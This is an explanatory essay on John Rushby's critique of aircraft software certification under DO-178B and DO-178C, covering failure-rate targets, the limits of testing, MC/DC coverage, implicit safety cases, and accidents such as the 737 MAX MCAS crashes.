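# John Rushby's critique of standards-based certification and its lessons for machine learning

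## How aircraft software is certified and why testing is not enough

John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. Since the early 1990s he has asked what the certification of aircraft software establishes. He has argued that certification by published standards suits airliners but may fail for systems unlike those the standards were written for, such as software that adapts or learns.

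Certification is an authority's judgement that deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm. For aircraft, the authority is a public regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. It approves whole aircraft or engines, never software alone, because the harm a software fault can do depends on what the software controls and what safeguards exist if it fails.

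### From hazards to software levels

The work starts with hazard analysis. A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. Engineers list the hazards of a design, judge how severe and how likely the resulting accidents are, and change the design where the combination is unacceptable. These changes can introduce new hazards. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of fire in a cargo hold. An automatic system that detects and suppresses fires reduces the danger, but engineers then have to assess how reliable the system is and what hazards it could create, for instance by going off when there is no fire.

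Regulations sort failure conditions into five categories: catastrophic, hazardous (also called severe-major), major, minor and no effect. A catastrophic condition prevents the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. A hazardous one may leave the crew too overloaded to work accurately. The worse the condition, the rarer it must be, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic one. Catastrophic conditions must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance explains as so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole service life of an aircraft type.

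As an aid to judgement, the same guidance gives a figure of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Rushby repeats a derivation from a textbook by Lloyd and Tye. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are a hundred conditions in all. For the fleet to complete its ten million hours without a catastrophe, each condition can occur at a rate of only about one in a billion per hour. A second derivation uses accident records. The generation of aircraft before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million hours, and systems failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Dividing that rate of one in ten million among a hundred conditions again gives one in a billion.

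Both derivations are rough. If all hundred conditions were at their limit, the imagined fleet would still average about one catastrophe in its lifetime, and recent aircraft types have fleets of far more than 100. Regulators have still kept the figure, along with limits of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

These rates apply to systems. Engineers refine the design from aircraft to system to subsystem to component. For each component, including software, they write requirements that it must implement correctly. The usual guide to showing that software is correct is DO-178B, which the aviation standards body RTCA issued in 1992. The FAA accepts it as "a means, but not the only means" of gaining approval. The applicant and the authority first agree which regulations and special conditions apply. The applicant then submits a plan for the software and, later, evidence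 that it followed the plan. Engineers employed by the manufacturers and approved by the FAA do much of the checking. In the early 1990s they carried out 90 to 95% of certification activities at Boeing and McDonnell Douglas.

The hazard analysis also determines the software level. Level A is for software whose misbehaviour could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, level B for software that could contribute to a hazardous one, and so on down to level E, where failure has no effect on safety. DO-178B describes 66 objectives, such as reviews of the requirements, tests of the code and records that trace each requirement to the code that implements it. All 66 apply at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. People other than the developers must carry out some of them. Level B has only one fewer objective than level A, although its tolerable failure rate is a hundred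 times higher, and DO-178B does not state an argument connecting the objectives to the failure rates. No objective requires the applicant to measure how often the software fails.

### Systematic failures and the billion-hour test

Rushby (1993) explains that omission in much of the third chapter of *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a report sponsored by the FAA and NASA and written mainly for FAA certifiers. He begins with two kinds of failure. Random failures come from wear, manufacturing defects or events such as a cosmic ray striking a chip. Systematic failures come from faults in specification, design or construction. Software has only systematic failures because nothing in it wears out. Faulty software fails every time it encounters the combination of internal state and input that triggers the fault.

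Software can still have a meaningful failure rate, because the inputs that reach an aircraft's computers over the years form a random process. Some sequences of inputs will trigger a fault, but most will not. A failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour means that the chance of meeting a triggering sequence is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. This rate is well defined but hard to determine.

Software is harder to certify by testing than a bridge or a wing. A wing that holds under a heavy load will also hold under a slightly lighter one, so a few tests cover many cases. Software moves through discrete states, and a tiny change in input can send it down a different path. Passing one test therefore gives little reason to trust the software on similar inputs that weren't tested, and testers who want a failure rate have to estimate it statistically by running the software for a long time under realistic conditions.

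How long? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, supply the result on which Rushby relies. Suppose the software fails at a constant but unknown rate, and has now run for t₀ hours without failing. An observer who began with no opinion, treating every possible rate as equally likely, should put the probability that it survives another t hours at

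t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so n failure-free hours support a median time to failure of only about n hours. After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another thousand is even, and the chance of surviving another billion is about one in a million. Claiming a median of a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours, which is a little over 114,000 years. Classical statistics generally gives an answer within a factor of ten of this one, so although the way the formula represents ignorance can be disputed, the difference is small compared with the gap between feasible testing and a billion hours.

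### Attempts to shorten the test

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. At NASA, Butler and Finelli calculated test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. One copy would be expected to run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to about 114,000 years and ten thousand copies to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

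Feeding inputs in faster than real time helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day needs 1.32 years of testing if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer already takes ten or more inputs a second, so there is almost no room to speed up its tests. Testers must also inject failures of the surrounding equipment and wait to see the effect of each one. Rushby estimated that parallel and accelerated testing together gain one or two orders of magnitude at most. Whether testing is feasible therefore depends on the system and the reliability target. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. He warns that where reliability can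 be quantified, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Reliability growth models are statistical models that predict how reliable a program has become from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers find and fix bugs. They work well for ordinary commercial software. At high reliability they run into diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be fixed first, leaving those that rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system and found that the total testing time was 22 times the achieved mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment on six programs, assuming that failure rates kept falling along the same trend. For one program, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take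 some 340,000 years. The most favourable of the six would need 45,000 years.

Those rare faults matter more for safety than one might expect. In data from large IBM systems, a third of the faults had a mean time to failure of more than 5,000 years. Such a fault is negligible on one machine, but Rushby points out that it could occur several times over the lifetime of a fleet of 500 systems.

Another idea, borrowed from hardware, is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have a voter take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together about three times in a million million. Testers could measure the individual rates and multiply them. But experiments have contradicted the assumption of independence. In the best known, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each ran on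 a million inputs, and versions failed together so much more often than independence predicts that the researchers rejected it at the 99% confidence level. Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, others are more likely to fail too. Without independence, testers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, and because that rate must be as low as the one required of the whole system, they have to run the original test after all. Diverse versions may well make a system safer, but nobody can show by how much, so DO-178B treats them as additional protection beyond the normal objectives.

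The formula above assumes that the observer starts out ignorant, but an engineer may already know that a good team built the software with good methods. Even for that engineer, a modest test is not enough. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the target is a median of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. A record of past success does not justify such a belief either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still one chance in twelve that it will miss the target.

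The researcher J. C. Laprie defended the use of track records. He noted that authorities certify products of a continuing process, and that some digital engine controllers were approaching a billion hours of service without a catastrophic failure. Rushby saw "much sense" in this argument but gave two reasons for doubt. First, nobody knows which features of the earlier projects made them succeed, and unusually talented people may have contributed. Second, the controllers with long records were far simpler than the systems then in development.

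### Fault data and formal methods

Because testing can supply so little of the confidence needed, the rest must come from analysis of the software and from the way it was built. Rushby found very little evidence that particular methods work for safety-critical software, so he turned to records of what goes wrong. A study by Lutz covered 387 software faults that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 197 could have had significant or catastrophic effects on the mission, but only three of the 197 were programming mistakes. Most of the other 194 lay within single modules, and two thirds of those came from flawed requirements. The rest arose at interfaces, half of them from misunderstandings about the hardware.

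Redundancy meant to protect an aircraft can also cause failures, as happened in flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter. Its three control computers ran without synchronisation, so they read the sensors at slightly different moments. On the 44th flight, these differences sent the computers down different branches of their programs, and each declared the others failed. The aircraft flew home on one digital channel, although no hardware had broken. Rushby found similar timing and coordination problems in other test aircraft, in spacecraft and in the telephone network.

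Rushby saw a place here for formal methods, which use mathematical logic to design and check hardware and software, so that engineers can calculate from a model how a system will behave. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every possible input. Rushby wanted the most rigorous kind of formal methods, with proofs checked by machine, for the few hardest problems, such as keeping redundant computers in agreement when parts fail. People can miss errors in proofs about such problems. One published proof about clock synchronisation turned out to have flaws in its main theorem and in four of its five lemmas.

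Rushby conceded that hard experimental evidence for the benefits of formal methods in safety-critical software was lacking. He did not expect them to replace unit testing, which runs the compiled code itself, whereas a proof concerns a model that may misdescribe the aircraft or the world. He argued that formal methods cannot eliminate doubt but can "circumscribe it" by settling some questions so that reviewers can concentrate on the others.

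Even with every technique available, he did not believe anyone could give assurance that software of significant complexity would fail less than once in a billion hours, and he thought engineers should not build systems that depend on such reliability. He wanted the software to have a backup that used a quite different technology. For airliners, that probably meant "stout cables" from the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, though the Airbus A320 was already flying under full computer control.

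Developing software to a given DO-178B level does not imply a failure rate either, and the standard does not allow safety engineers to use the level as if it did in their calculations. An authority can examine the developers' plans, reviews, analyses and test results. Rushby called it a "rather chastening conclusion" that the standards are based on "how hard we tried" because nobody can measure "how well we've done".

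## The argument that DO-178B leaves out

Rushby's 1993 report explained why authorities look at how developers build and check software. It did not explain how the resulting plans, reviews and test results support the conclusion that an aircraft is safe. He addressed that question in a series of papers between 2007 and 2011.

### Claims, evidence and argument

Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, starts from the idea that every certification rests on claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable. The evidence consists of the results of tests, reviews and analyses. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence justifies the claims. A document that sets out all three is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claims concern safety.

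A standard can prescribe methods or, like DO-178B, set objectives and let developers choose how to meet them. Under either kind, the applicant submits the evidence the standard lists, while regulations generally supply the claims. Where an authority requires a safety case, the applicant must also write out the argument, usually to an agreed outline, and the authority or a third party judges it. This practice began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters.

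In his 2011 paper, Rushby suggested that when a standards committee debates what evidence to require, we can think of it as building a general safety case for the kind of system it has in mind. An argument about safety, the standard's implicit assurance case, presumably guides the debate, but committees seldom formulate it or write it down. They publish only the list of required evidence.

The omission matters most when a system differs from the ones the committee had in mind. Some of the listed evidence may then be unnecessary, and some may be inadequate. If the argument were written down, a reviewer could notice that one of its steps fails for this system. Without it, the reviewer may miss the problem and approve the system, because "the only requirement is that the evidence should satisfy the standard".

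It is also hard to tell how much evidence is enough. A certification authority is unsure both how often the software will fail and how far to trust the process meant to keep failures rare. Standards require more evidence at higher assurance levels but don't state which of these doubts each item reduces. As far as Rushby could tell, the implicit argument was that "more is better".

### What MC/DC is for

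Rushby's main example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the logic of a program. At level C, tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must achieve MC/DC, which means showing that each condition within a decision independently affects the outcome.

Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot or an automatic system has commanded it. The three conditions have eight possible combinations. Two tests would satisfy the level B rule for this decision, and four are enough for MC/DC:

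| Test | On the ground | Pilot's command | Automatic command | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for the pilot's command, and of tests 3 and 4 for the automatic command. The reduction in the number of tests grows quickly as conditions are added. A decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations, but MC/DC may need as few as 21 tests.

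Developers have to derive these tests from the requirements and then measure the coverage of the code. Suppose the requirements for the reversers mention only the ground and the pilot. No test derived from them would switch on the automatic command, so the developers would see a gap in coverage and have to find out why.

Rushby saw three purposes this arrangement could serve. The obvious one is thorough testing. Another is to force developers to write detailed requirements, because tests derived from the requirements can cover the code fully only if the requirements branch in nearly the same way as the code. The third is to expose code that no requirement calls for and that appears unreachable. Such code sometimes turns out to be reachable, and then the software does something nobody intended.

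Some certification experts told Rushby that the real benefit was better requirements. Researchers who applied static analysis, which inspects code without running it, to level A and level B avionics software found significant numbers of anomalies, with no discernible difference in rates between the levels. If the experts are right, this may be because, as Rushby suggested, some suppliers write equally detailed requirements at both levels and only run more tests at level A.

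The uncertainty about purpose becomes a practical problem when an applicant wants to use a different method. DO-178B allows this if the new method satisfies the "intent" of the objective, but it seldom states the intent. According to the 2011 presentation *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, the applicant alone must convince the authority.

An applicant might propose a tool that reads the code and generates tests with full MC/DC coverage. The testing would be as thorough as before, as measured by coverage. But the tool would generate a test for the automatic reverser command even if no requirement mentioned it, so developers would no longer see a coverage gap indicating that the requirements were too vague or the code unwanted. An authority that thought thorough testing was the only purpose could accept the tool without noticing the loss of these other two benefits. Rushby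 therefore wanted standards to document the intent of each objective and, preferably, to include a full argument from the required evidence to stated safety goals.

### Correct software and safe aircraft

Another gap lies between safety analysis and DO-178B. Safety analysis stops at the software requirements, and DO-178B covers only whether the code implements them correctly. In a fuel system, for example, the requirements might specify exactly how to pump fuel from tank to tank, while the safety analysis is about keeping the engines supplied and the aircraft balanced. If the pumping rules are wrong, code can follow them perfectly and still starve an engine.

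*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) cites critics who called DO-178B a correctness standard for this reason. Two of them, Amey and Hilton, complained that a developer "can only state that the whole box has been tested to level A".

Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, defended the division of labour. His *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012) sets out the reasoning he found implied in DO-178B's successor. According to this reasoning, correctness does not imply safety in general, but software that meets its requirements is safe enough if those requirements include everything needed for adequate safety. Aircraft developers also have a way to correct omissions. When software designers add requirements that do not trace back to the system's requirements, they must send them to the safety engineers for assessment.

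This reasoning is valid, but it depends on complete requirements, which DO-178C leaves to a separate safety process. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) acknowledge that developers who follow the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements. They add that DO-178C alone would be a poor choice for industries in which software developers write their own requirements. The danger appears to be real, since flawed requirements accounted for many of the serious faults in the spacecraft data in Rushby's 1993 report.

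Rushby proposed continuing the safety analysis into the software. Developers would then try to show that the implementation adds no new hazards, which he expected to be simpler and more useful than showing that it matches its specification exactly.

### Objections to explicit safety cases

Rushby thought that standards had some advantages over safety cases. Standards incorporate lessons from many earlier projects and set a "floor", so systems built to them are very likely to be adequately safe. A standard may also have more collective support, from its committee and the workforce trained to use it, than one applicant's safety case can get. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, observes that some people who build assurance cases ignore the knowledge in standards, and considers it sensible to combine the two.

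The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and an independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found serious faults in its safety case. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work in 2004–05, which produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". He said the safety case missed obvious risks, lacked input from the people who operated the aircraft, and assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. He described a culture of "paper safety", and his list of faults also included "compliance-only exercises" and "audits of process only", which are close to Rushby's complaints about standards. An explicit argument evidently does not prevent box-ticking. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases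 "Risk Cases".

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made a more general criticism. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her objections. The first is confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to seek supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The second is that they may write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer influence the design. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject the premise that developers write them only at the end, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a case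 free of this bias.

Certification by standards may not avoid the problem either. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the FAA's approved engineers, who work for the manufacturers they check, do not "suffer from it in spades". His question is fair, but it shows at most that the two approaches share a weakness. DO-178B at least fixes the list of evidence before anyone knows how a particular product will turn out, so an applicant has less freedom to select the favourable parts.

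A further objection concerns how much freedom applicants should have. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010) accept that software fails differently from other engineered products, but ask whether this justifies regulating it differently. In other fields of engineering, regulators often prescribe the analyses for a particular kind of product. A safety case lets the applicant choose the analyses and argue that the choice was good, which makes the regulator's job harder when the methods are new.

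### Checking an argument by machine

Rushby conceded that a large argument can look plausible and still contain a flaw. His reply, developed in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), was that computers can check part of it. Some supporters of safety cases doubted this. They preferred the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument, in which people justify conclusions with qualifiers such as "presumably". Rushby thought that doubts in certification mostly concern facts, so engineers can write them down as assumptions. A step in the argument then takes the form

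A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which means that, under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, it is provable that the design S satisfies the claim C. If an assumption is missing, the proof fails. Software can check the proof, leaving experts free to judge whether the assumptions are true.

Rushby's example is a self-checking pair, loosely based on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340-600. Two computers receive the same sensor data and should calculate the same command. A checker passes on the first computer's command and compares it with the second's. If the commands ever differ, the checker permanently raises a fault flag. The informal argument for this design is that the computers fail independently, so comparing them will reveal a fault in either one.

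Rushby wrote an abstract model in which a healthy computer calculates the right command and a faulty one can produce any other. He then used a model checker, a program that searches for sequences of events that violate a stated claim. When it found no such sequence within a set number of steps, he used it to try to prove the claim for sequences of any length.

Rushby began with the claim that the flag goes up whenever either computer is faulty. In a twentieth of a second, the model checker found a counterexample in which both computers were faulty and produced the same wrong command. When he limited the claim to a fault in exactly one computer, the proof succeeded. The design therefore needs the assumption that two faulty computers produce different commands. Engineers have to justify part of that assumption outside the model, for instance by giving the computers separate power supplies so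 that one bad voltage cannot disrupt both.

Next, he added the mechanism that distributes the sensor data. Such a mechanism can fail in more complicated ways than people often assume. For example, a weak voltage may register as a 0 in one computer and a 1 in the other. The model checker now found a case in which the computers received different data but, because of errors, produced the same command. Ruling this out required a second assumption, that different inputs produce different outputs. Engineers can deal with this case by having the checker compare the computers' inputs as well as their commands.

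The last claim, the one that matters for safety, was that if the flag is down, the command is the one a faultless computer would have given. The proof failed at first because the distributor could send the same wrong data to both computers. It succeeded after Rushby added a third assumption, that data the computers agree on are correct. If any one of the three assumptions is removed, the model checker finds a counterexample.

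Engineers who had started with the word "independently" would now have three specific statements to investigate, which is real progress. But the last two assumptions emerged only after Rushby thought of adding the distributor to the model. A machine can prove that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it cannot identify a component or hazard that nobody entered, so it would not have supplied the risks missing from the Nimrod case. In the later paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge that logic is not enough and combine logical soundness with estimates of probability, a deliberate search for counterarguments and an assessment of the remaining risks.

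### Looking for the implicit case

Rushby wrote only that people "can think of" a committee's work as building a safety case. Researchers can investigate whether DO-178B or its successor really contains one, and two sources are relevant to that question.

DO-248C is a companion to DO-178C with 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief rationale. It appeared too late for Rushby's 2011 paper. Holloway reports that it explains MC/DC as a compromise. The committee wanted tests to explore all the logic in level A software but considered it impractical to try every combination, so it adapted a method from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had used. For level C, the rationale says only that the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory. It also leaves out the reasons for anything it regards as standard software engineering.

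DO-248C gives three purposes for measuring code coverage: to evaluate how thorough the requirements-based tests are, to provide evidence that developers have verified the code's structure to the degree its level requires, and to help show that the software has no unintended functions. This list supports two of Rushby's three purposes but omits detailed requirements, which some of his experts had considered the main benefit. An authority that judged a substitute for MC/DC by this list could still lose that benefit.

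The other source is Explicate '78, a NASA project for the FAA that tried to reconstruct the whole assurance case in DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon kept to the wording of the documents and speculated as little as possible about reasons. They also finished the reconstruction before judging the argument. FAA staff, including the agency's former chief scientist for software, reviewed drafts.

In the argument they recovered, the top claim at level D is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims support it: the software requirements properly refine the system's requirements, and the finished code properly refines the software requirements. A separate "confidence argument" gives reasons to trust this evidence, such as adequate planning and control of changes. Higher levels build on the lower ones. All the differences between levels B and A are in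 the confidence argument, so MC/DC serves there as a reason to trust the tests.

Holloway and Graydon often could not recover the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. At level D, for example, developers must show that the software requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system's requirements, and can be traced to them. The documents don't explain why this is enough, so Holloway and Graydon could write only that it "is sufficient for Level D software". Level C adds, also without explanation, that the software requirements must be verifiable, conform to standards and contain accurate algorithms.

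Because they had ruled out speculation, such empty steps were inevitable wherever the documents gave no explanation. But they also report that the DO-178C committee tried to write a comprehensive rationale and had trouble agreeing on one. Members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on the specific reasons and even less on why particular objectives belonged to particular levels. The committee of 1992 may have been more united, but these findings count against the idea that a finished argument existed and went unpublished. The members seem to have agreed on a list of evidence while holding different arguments for it. To document the intent of each objective, as Rushby proposed, a committee would have to settle those disagreements.

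Holloway and Graydon thought the overall argument reasonable in the abstract, provided that a sound safety process supplies the requirements. They could not judge most of the supporting steps without details of an actual project. They also thought it feasible to develop an alternative set of objectives based on an explicit case. The FAA was already working on one, a minimal set of "overarching properties" that would give applicants an optional route to approval.

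## What the safety record says about DO-178B

Airliners certified under DO-178B have an excellent safety record. In his 2011 paper, Rushby asked how much of the credit belongs to the guidelines. Level A software has to fail less often than level B software, but at the higher levels DO-178B requires more evidence that the code matches its requirements. Rushby began by asking why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

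### Possible perfection

Rushby's answer uses an idea that Bertolino and Strigini, and also Littlewood, had introduced over a decade earlier. In their sense, software is perfect if it would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. Perfection is judged against what the requirements should have been, which may differ from the written ones. For example, code that follows bad written rules for pumping fuel is correct but imperfect.

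An assessor can't be certain that a program is perfect, but can judge how probable it is. In slides for a talk on the same subject, Rushby explains that this probability suits the evidence DO-178B requires, because reviews and proofs concern everything a program might do. They therefore provide evidence about whether it could ever fail, but little about how often. He interprets the probability of perfection as the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job with the same amount of checking. More checking should raise that share.

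A short calculation connects perfection with failure. Consider a system that has to act only on certain occasions, called demands, as a reactor's emergency shutdown does. On a randomly chosen demand,

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero. If an assessor puts cautious values on the other two probabilities, the result is an upper bound:

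P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails | imperfect)

Rushby admitted to "cutting a lot of corners" here. Aircraft software runs continuously, so a full analysis needs failure rates per hour. Also, an assessor can multiply the two numbers only if doubts about one are independent of doubts about the other.

Nuclear and aviation authorities use the two factors in opposite ways. Nuclear assessors assume the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and typically require enough random testing to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. If they accepted that good development gives even a 90% chance of perfection, they could test to one failure in a hundred demands instead, which takes about 460 tests.

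Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1. The probability of imperfection must then be as low as the tolerable failure rate. Taken literally, this requirement means that no more than about one level A program in a billion could contain a dangerous fault.

### Rushby's estimate

Perhaps DO-178B does achieve this. In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software. If the fleets had flown enough hours to show a failure rate below one in a billion, the guidelines might deserve the credit.

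Rushby was sceptical, because software had played a part in one accident and several lesser incidents. The programs involved must have flown far less than a billion hours, so he put the failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, "or worse". He also thought that some of the credit belonged to testing. Manufacturers test complete systems and aircraft very heavily, although they claim no reliability figure from it under DO-178B. He supposed that this testing holds the failure rate of imperfect software to about 10⁻³. The rest follows by division:

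10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On this estimate, about one level A program in ten thousand is imperfect. Rushby presented both the optimistic and sceptical readings in his slides and wrote that he did not know which was true.

Both inputs are guesses. Rushby did not count the hours the faulty programs had flown. One contributor to the mailing-list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* inferred a rate of about 10⁻⁸ from Boeing's accident statistics for aircraft such as the Airbus A320, which would make the answer one in a hundred thousand. The testing figure is based only on the fact that manufacturers do a great deal of testing.

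Rushby wrote his result as an upper limit, "less than" one in ten thousand, but it is better read as a rough central estimate because the arithmetic doesn't support a limit. If testing is better than he assumed, so that imperfect programs fail at a rate of only 10⁻⁴, then more programs must be imperfect to produce the same number of failures, and his estimate rises to one in a thousand.

### What went wrong in the incidents

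The one accident on Rushby's list happened on 7 October 2008, when an Airbus A330 suffered an upset, a sudden departure from normal flight, near Learmonth in Western Australia. Several people were seriously injured. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, attribute it to a poor filtering algorithm that let through false spikes in the data on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The list also includes an upset of a Boeing 777 north-west of Perth on 1 August 2005.

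Littlewood and Rushby describe another of the incidents in detail. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier was responsible for sending the commands. Both had known faults that the rules allowed in flight. The "healthier" computer calculated the right commands but could not transmit them to the pumps.

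A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device's signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. The designers' mistaken definition of a healthy computer affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning system.

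In the incident reports, Rushby found that essentially all flight software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This is good evidence that developers who follow DO-178B catch coding mistakes before they do harm. It also suggests that the weak point is the step from the system's requirements to the software's, even though some of the standard's objectives cover that step. However, the sample is small, and outsiders see only the faults that caused a reportable incident, because companies do not publish their internal data.

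*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, by the software engineers Daniels and Tudor (2022), adds two accidents in which an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway. At Warsaw in 1993, the braking devices deployed late because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main wheel struts registered the aircraft's weight. At São Paulo in 2007, a requirement prevented reverse thrust unless the pilot had moved both thrust levers to idle or reverse, and the pilot had moved only one. In both cases, the software followed a requirement that contributed to the accident.

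These accidents happened before Rushby wrote that no crash had been ascribed to software. His statement is true if "software error" means a departure from the written requirements. But under his own definition of perfection, a bad requirement is also a fault, so the record was already worse than he said.

The incidents also make a rate of one imperfect program in ten thousand seem optimistic. If three programs of comparable criticality were imperfect, that rate would imply about 30,000 such programs in total, which seems like a lot for an industry with few suppliers.

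The static-analysis study described earlier is a rare comparison of code from different levels, and the anomalies it found gave no sign that level A software is better than level B. In 2007 Rushby called the number of anomalies "disturbing", but he also took some hope from the study because it suggested that static analysis could find things that testing had missed. An anomaly in the code does not necessarily endanger the aircraft, so the study does not measure imperfection.

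### Explanations outside the standard

If DO-178B alone is a weaker guarantee than the safety record suggests, something else must be keeping aircraft safe, and Rushby proposed several possibilities. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings shape later standards and designs. Airliners also resemble one another and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so a committee that takes years to revise its guidelines can keep up. Few companies supply aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience and a culture of safety, and tend to follow the purpose of a guideline as well as its letter. Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus, which integrate the systems into an aircraft, worked closely with these suppliers and could catch problems between systems.

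All of these are plausible, but the record can't show how much each one contributes, because the same airliners had all of them as well as DO-178B. A useful comparison would need experienced companies working without the guidelines, or inexperienced ones working with them.

By 2011 the industry was moving towards the second arrangement. Manufacturers were outsourcing software to countries with no tradition of safety culture and supervising their subcontractors less closely. The approved engineers who checked the work there were often outside consultants, who might know the system less well. If the safety record got worse under the same guidelines, that would be evidence for Rushby's other explanations.

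The safety record would not be clean evidence about DO-178B, because the software was changing too. Flight software doubles in size about every two years, and Rushby expected failures of every severity to grow exponentially if the number of faults per line stayed constant. More software can still make flying safer overall. Software-based systems that warn pilots of terrain ahead have largely eliminated a type of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

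### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) recounts how a failed sensor gave falsely high readings and MCAS activated repeatedly while the pilots struggled to regain control.

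In the mailing-list thread *Correctness by Construction*, Daniels (2020) describes two design changes. A single sensor could now trigger MCAS, and each activation could move the stabiliser, the surface that trims the nose up or down, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Ladkin (2020) quotes a message from Daniels, who found no evidence that the software had departed from its requirements. The engineers seem to have considered only a single activation and not to have foreseen that repeated ones could drive the stabiliser fully nose-down.

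MCAS also had the wrong software level. Boeing had argued that an MCAS failure would at worst be major, not catastrophic, and the FAA accepted level C. In *Correctness by Construction*, Daniels calls Boeing's reasons "very poor" and faults the FAA for accepting them. In another message in the same thread, the writer notes that such a classification may depend on pilots recovering from the failure. The writer knew of no rule requiring engineers to revise the level if studies showed that pilots had difficulty recovering.

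Official inquiries also examined factors other than the software. A committee of the US House of Representatives put the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing first among the main failings it identified. Daniels argued that delegation was not the direct cause, because the FAA would also have paid little attention to level C software under its older system.

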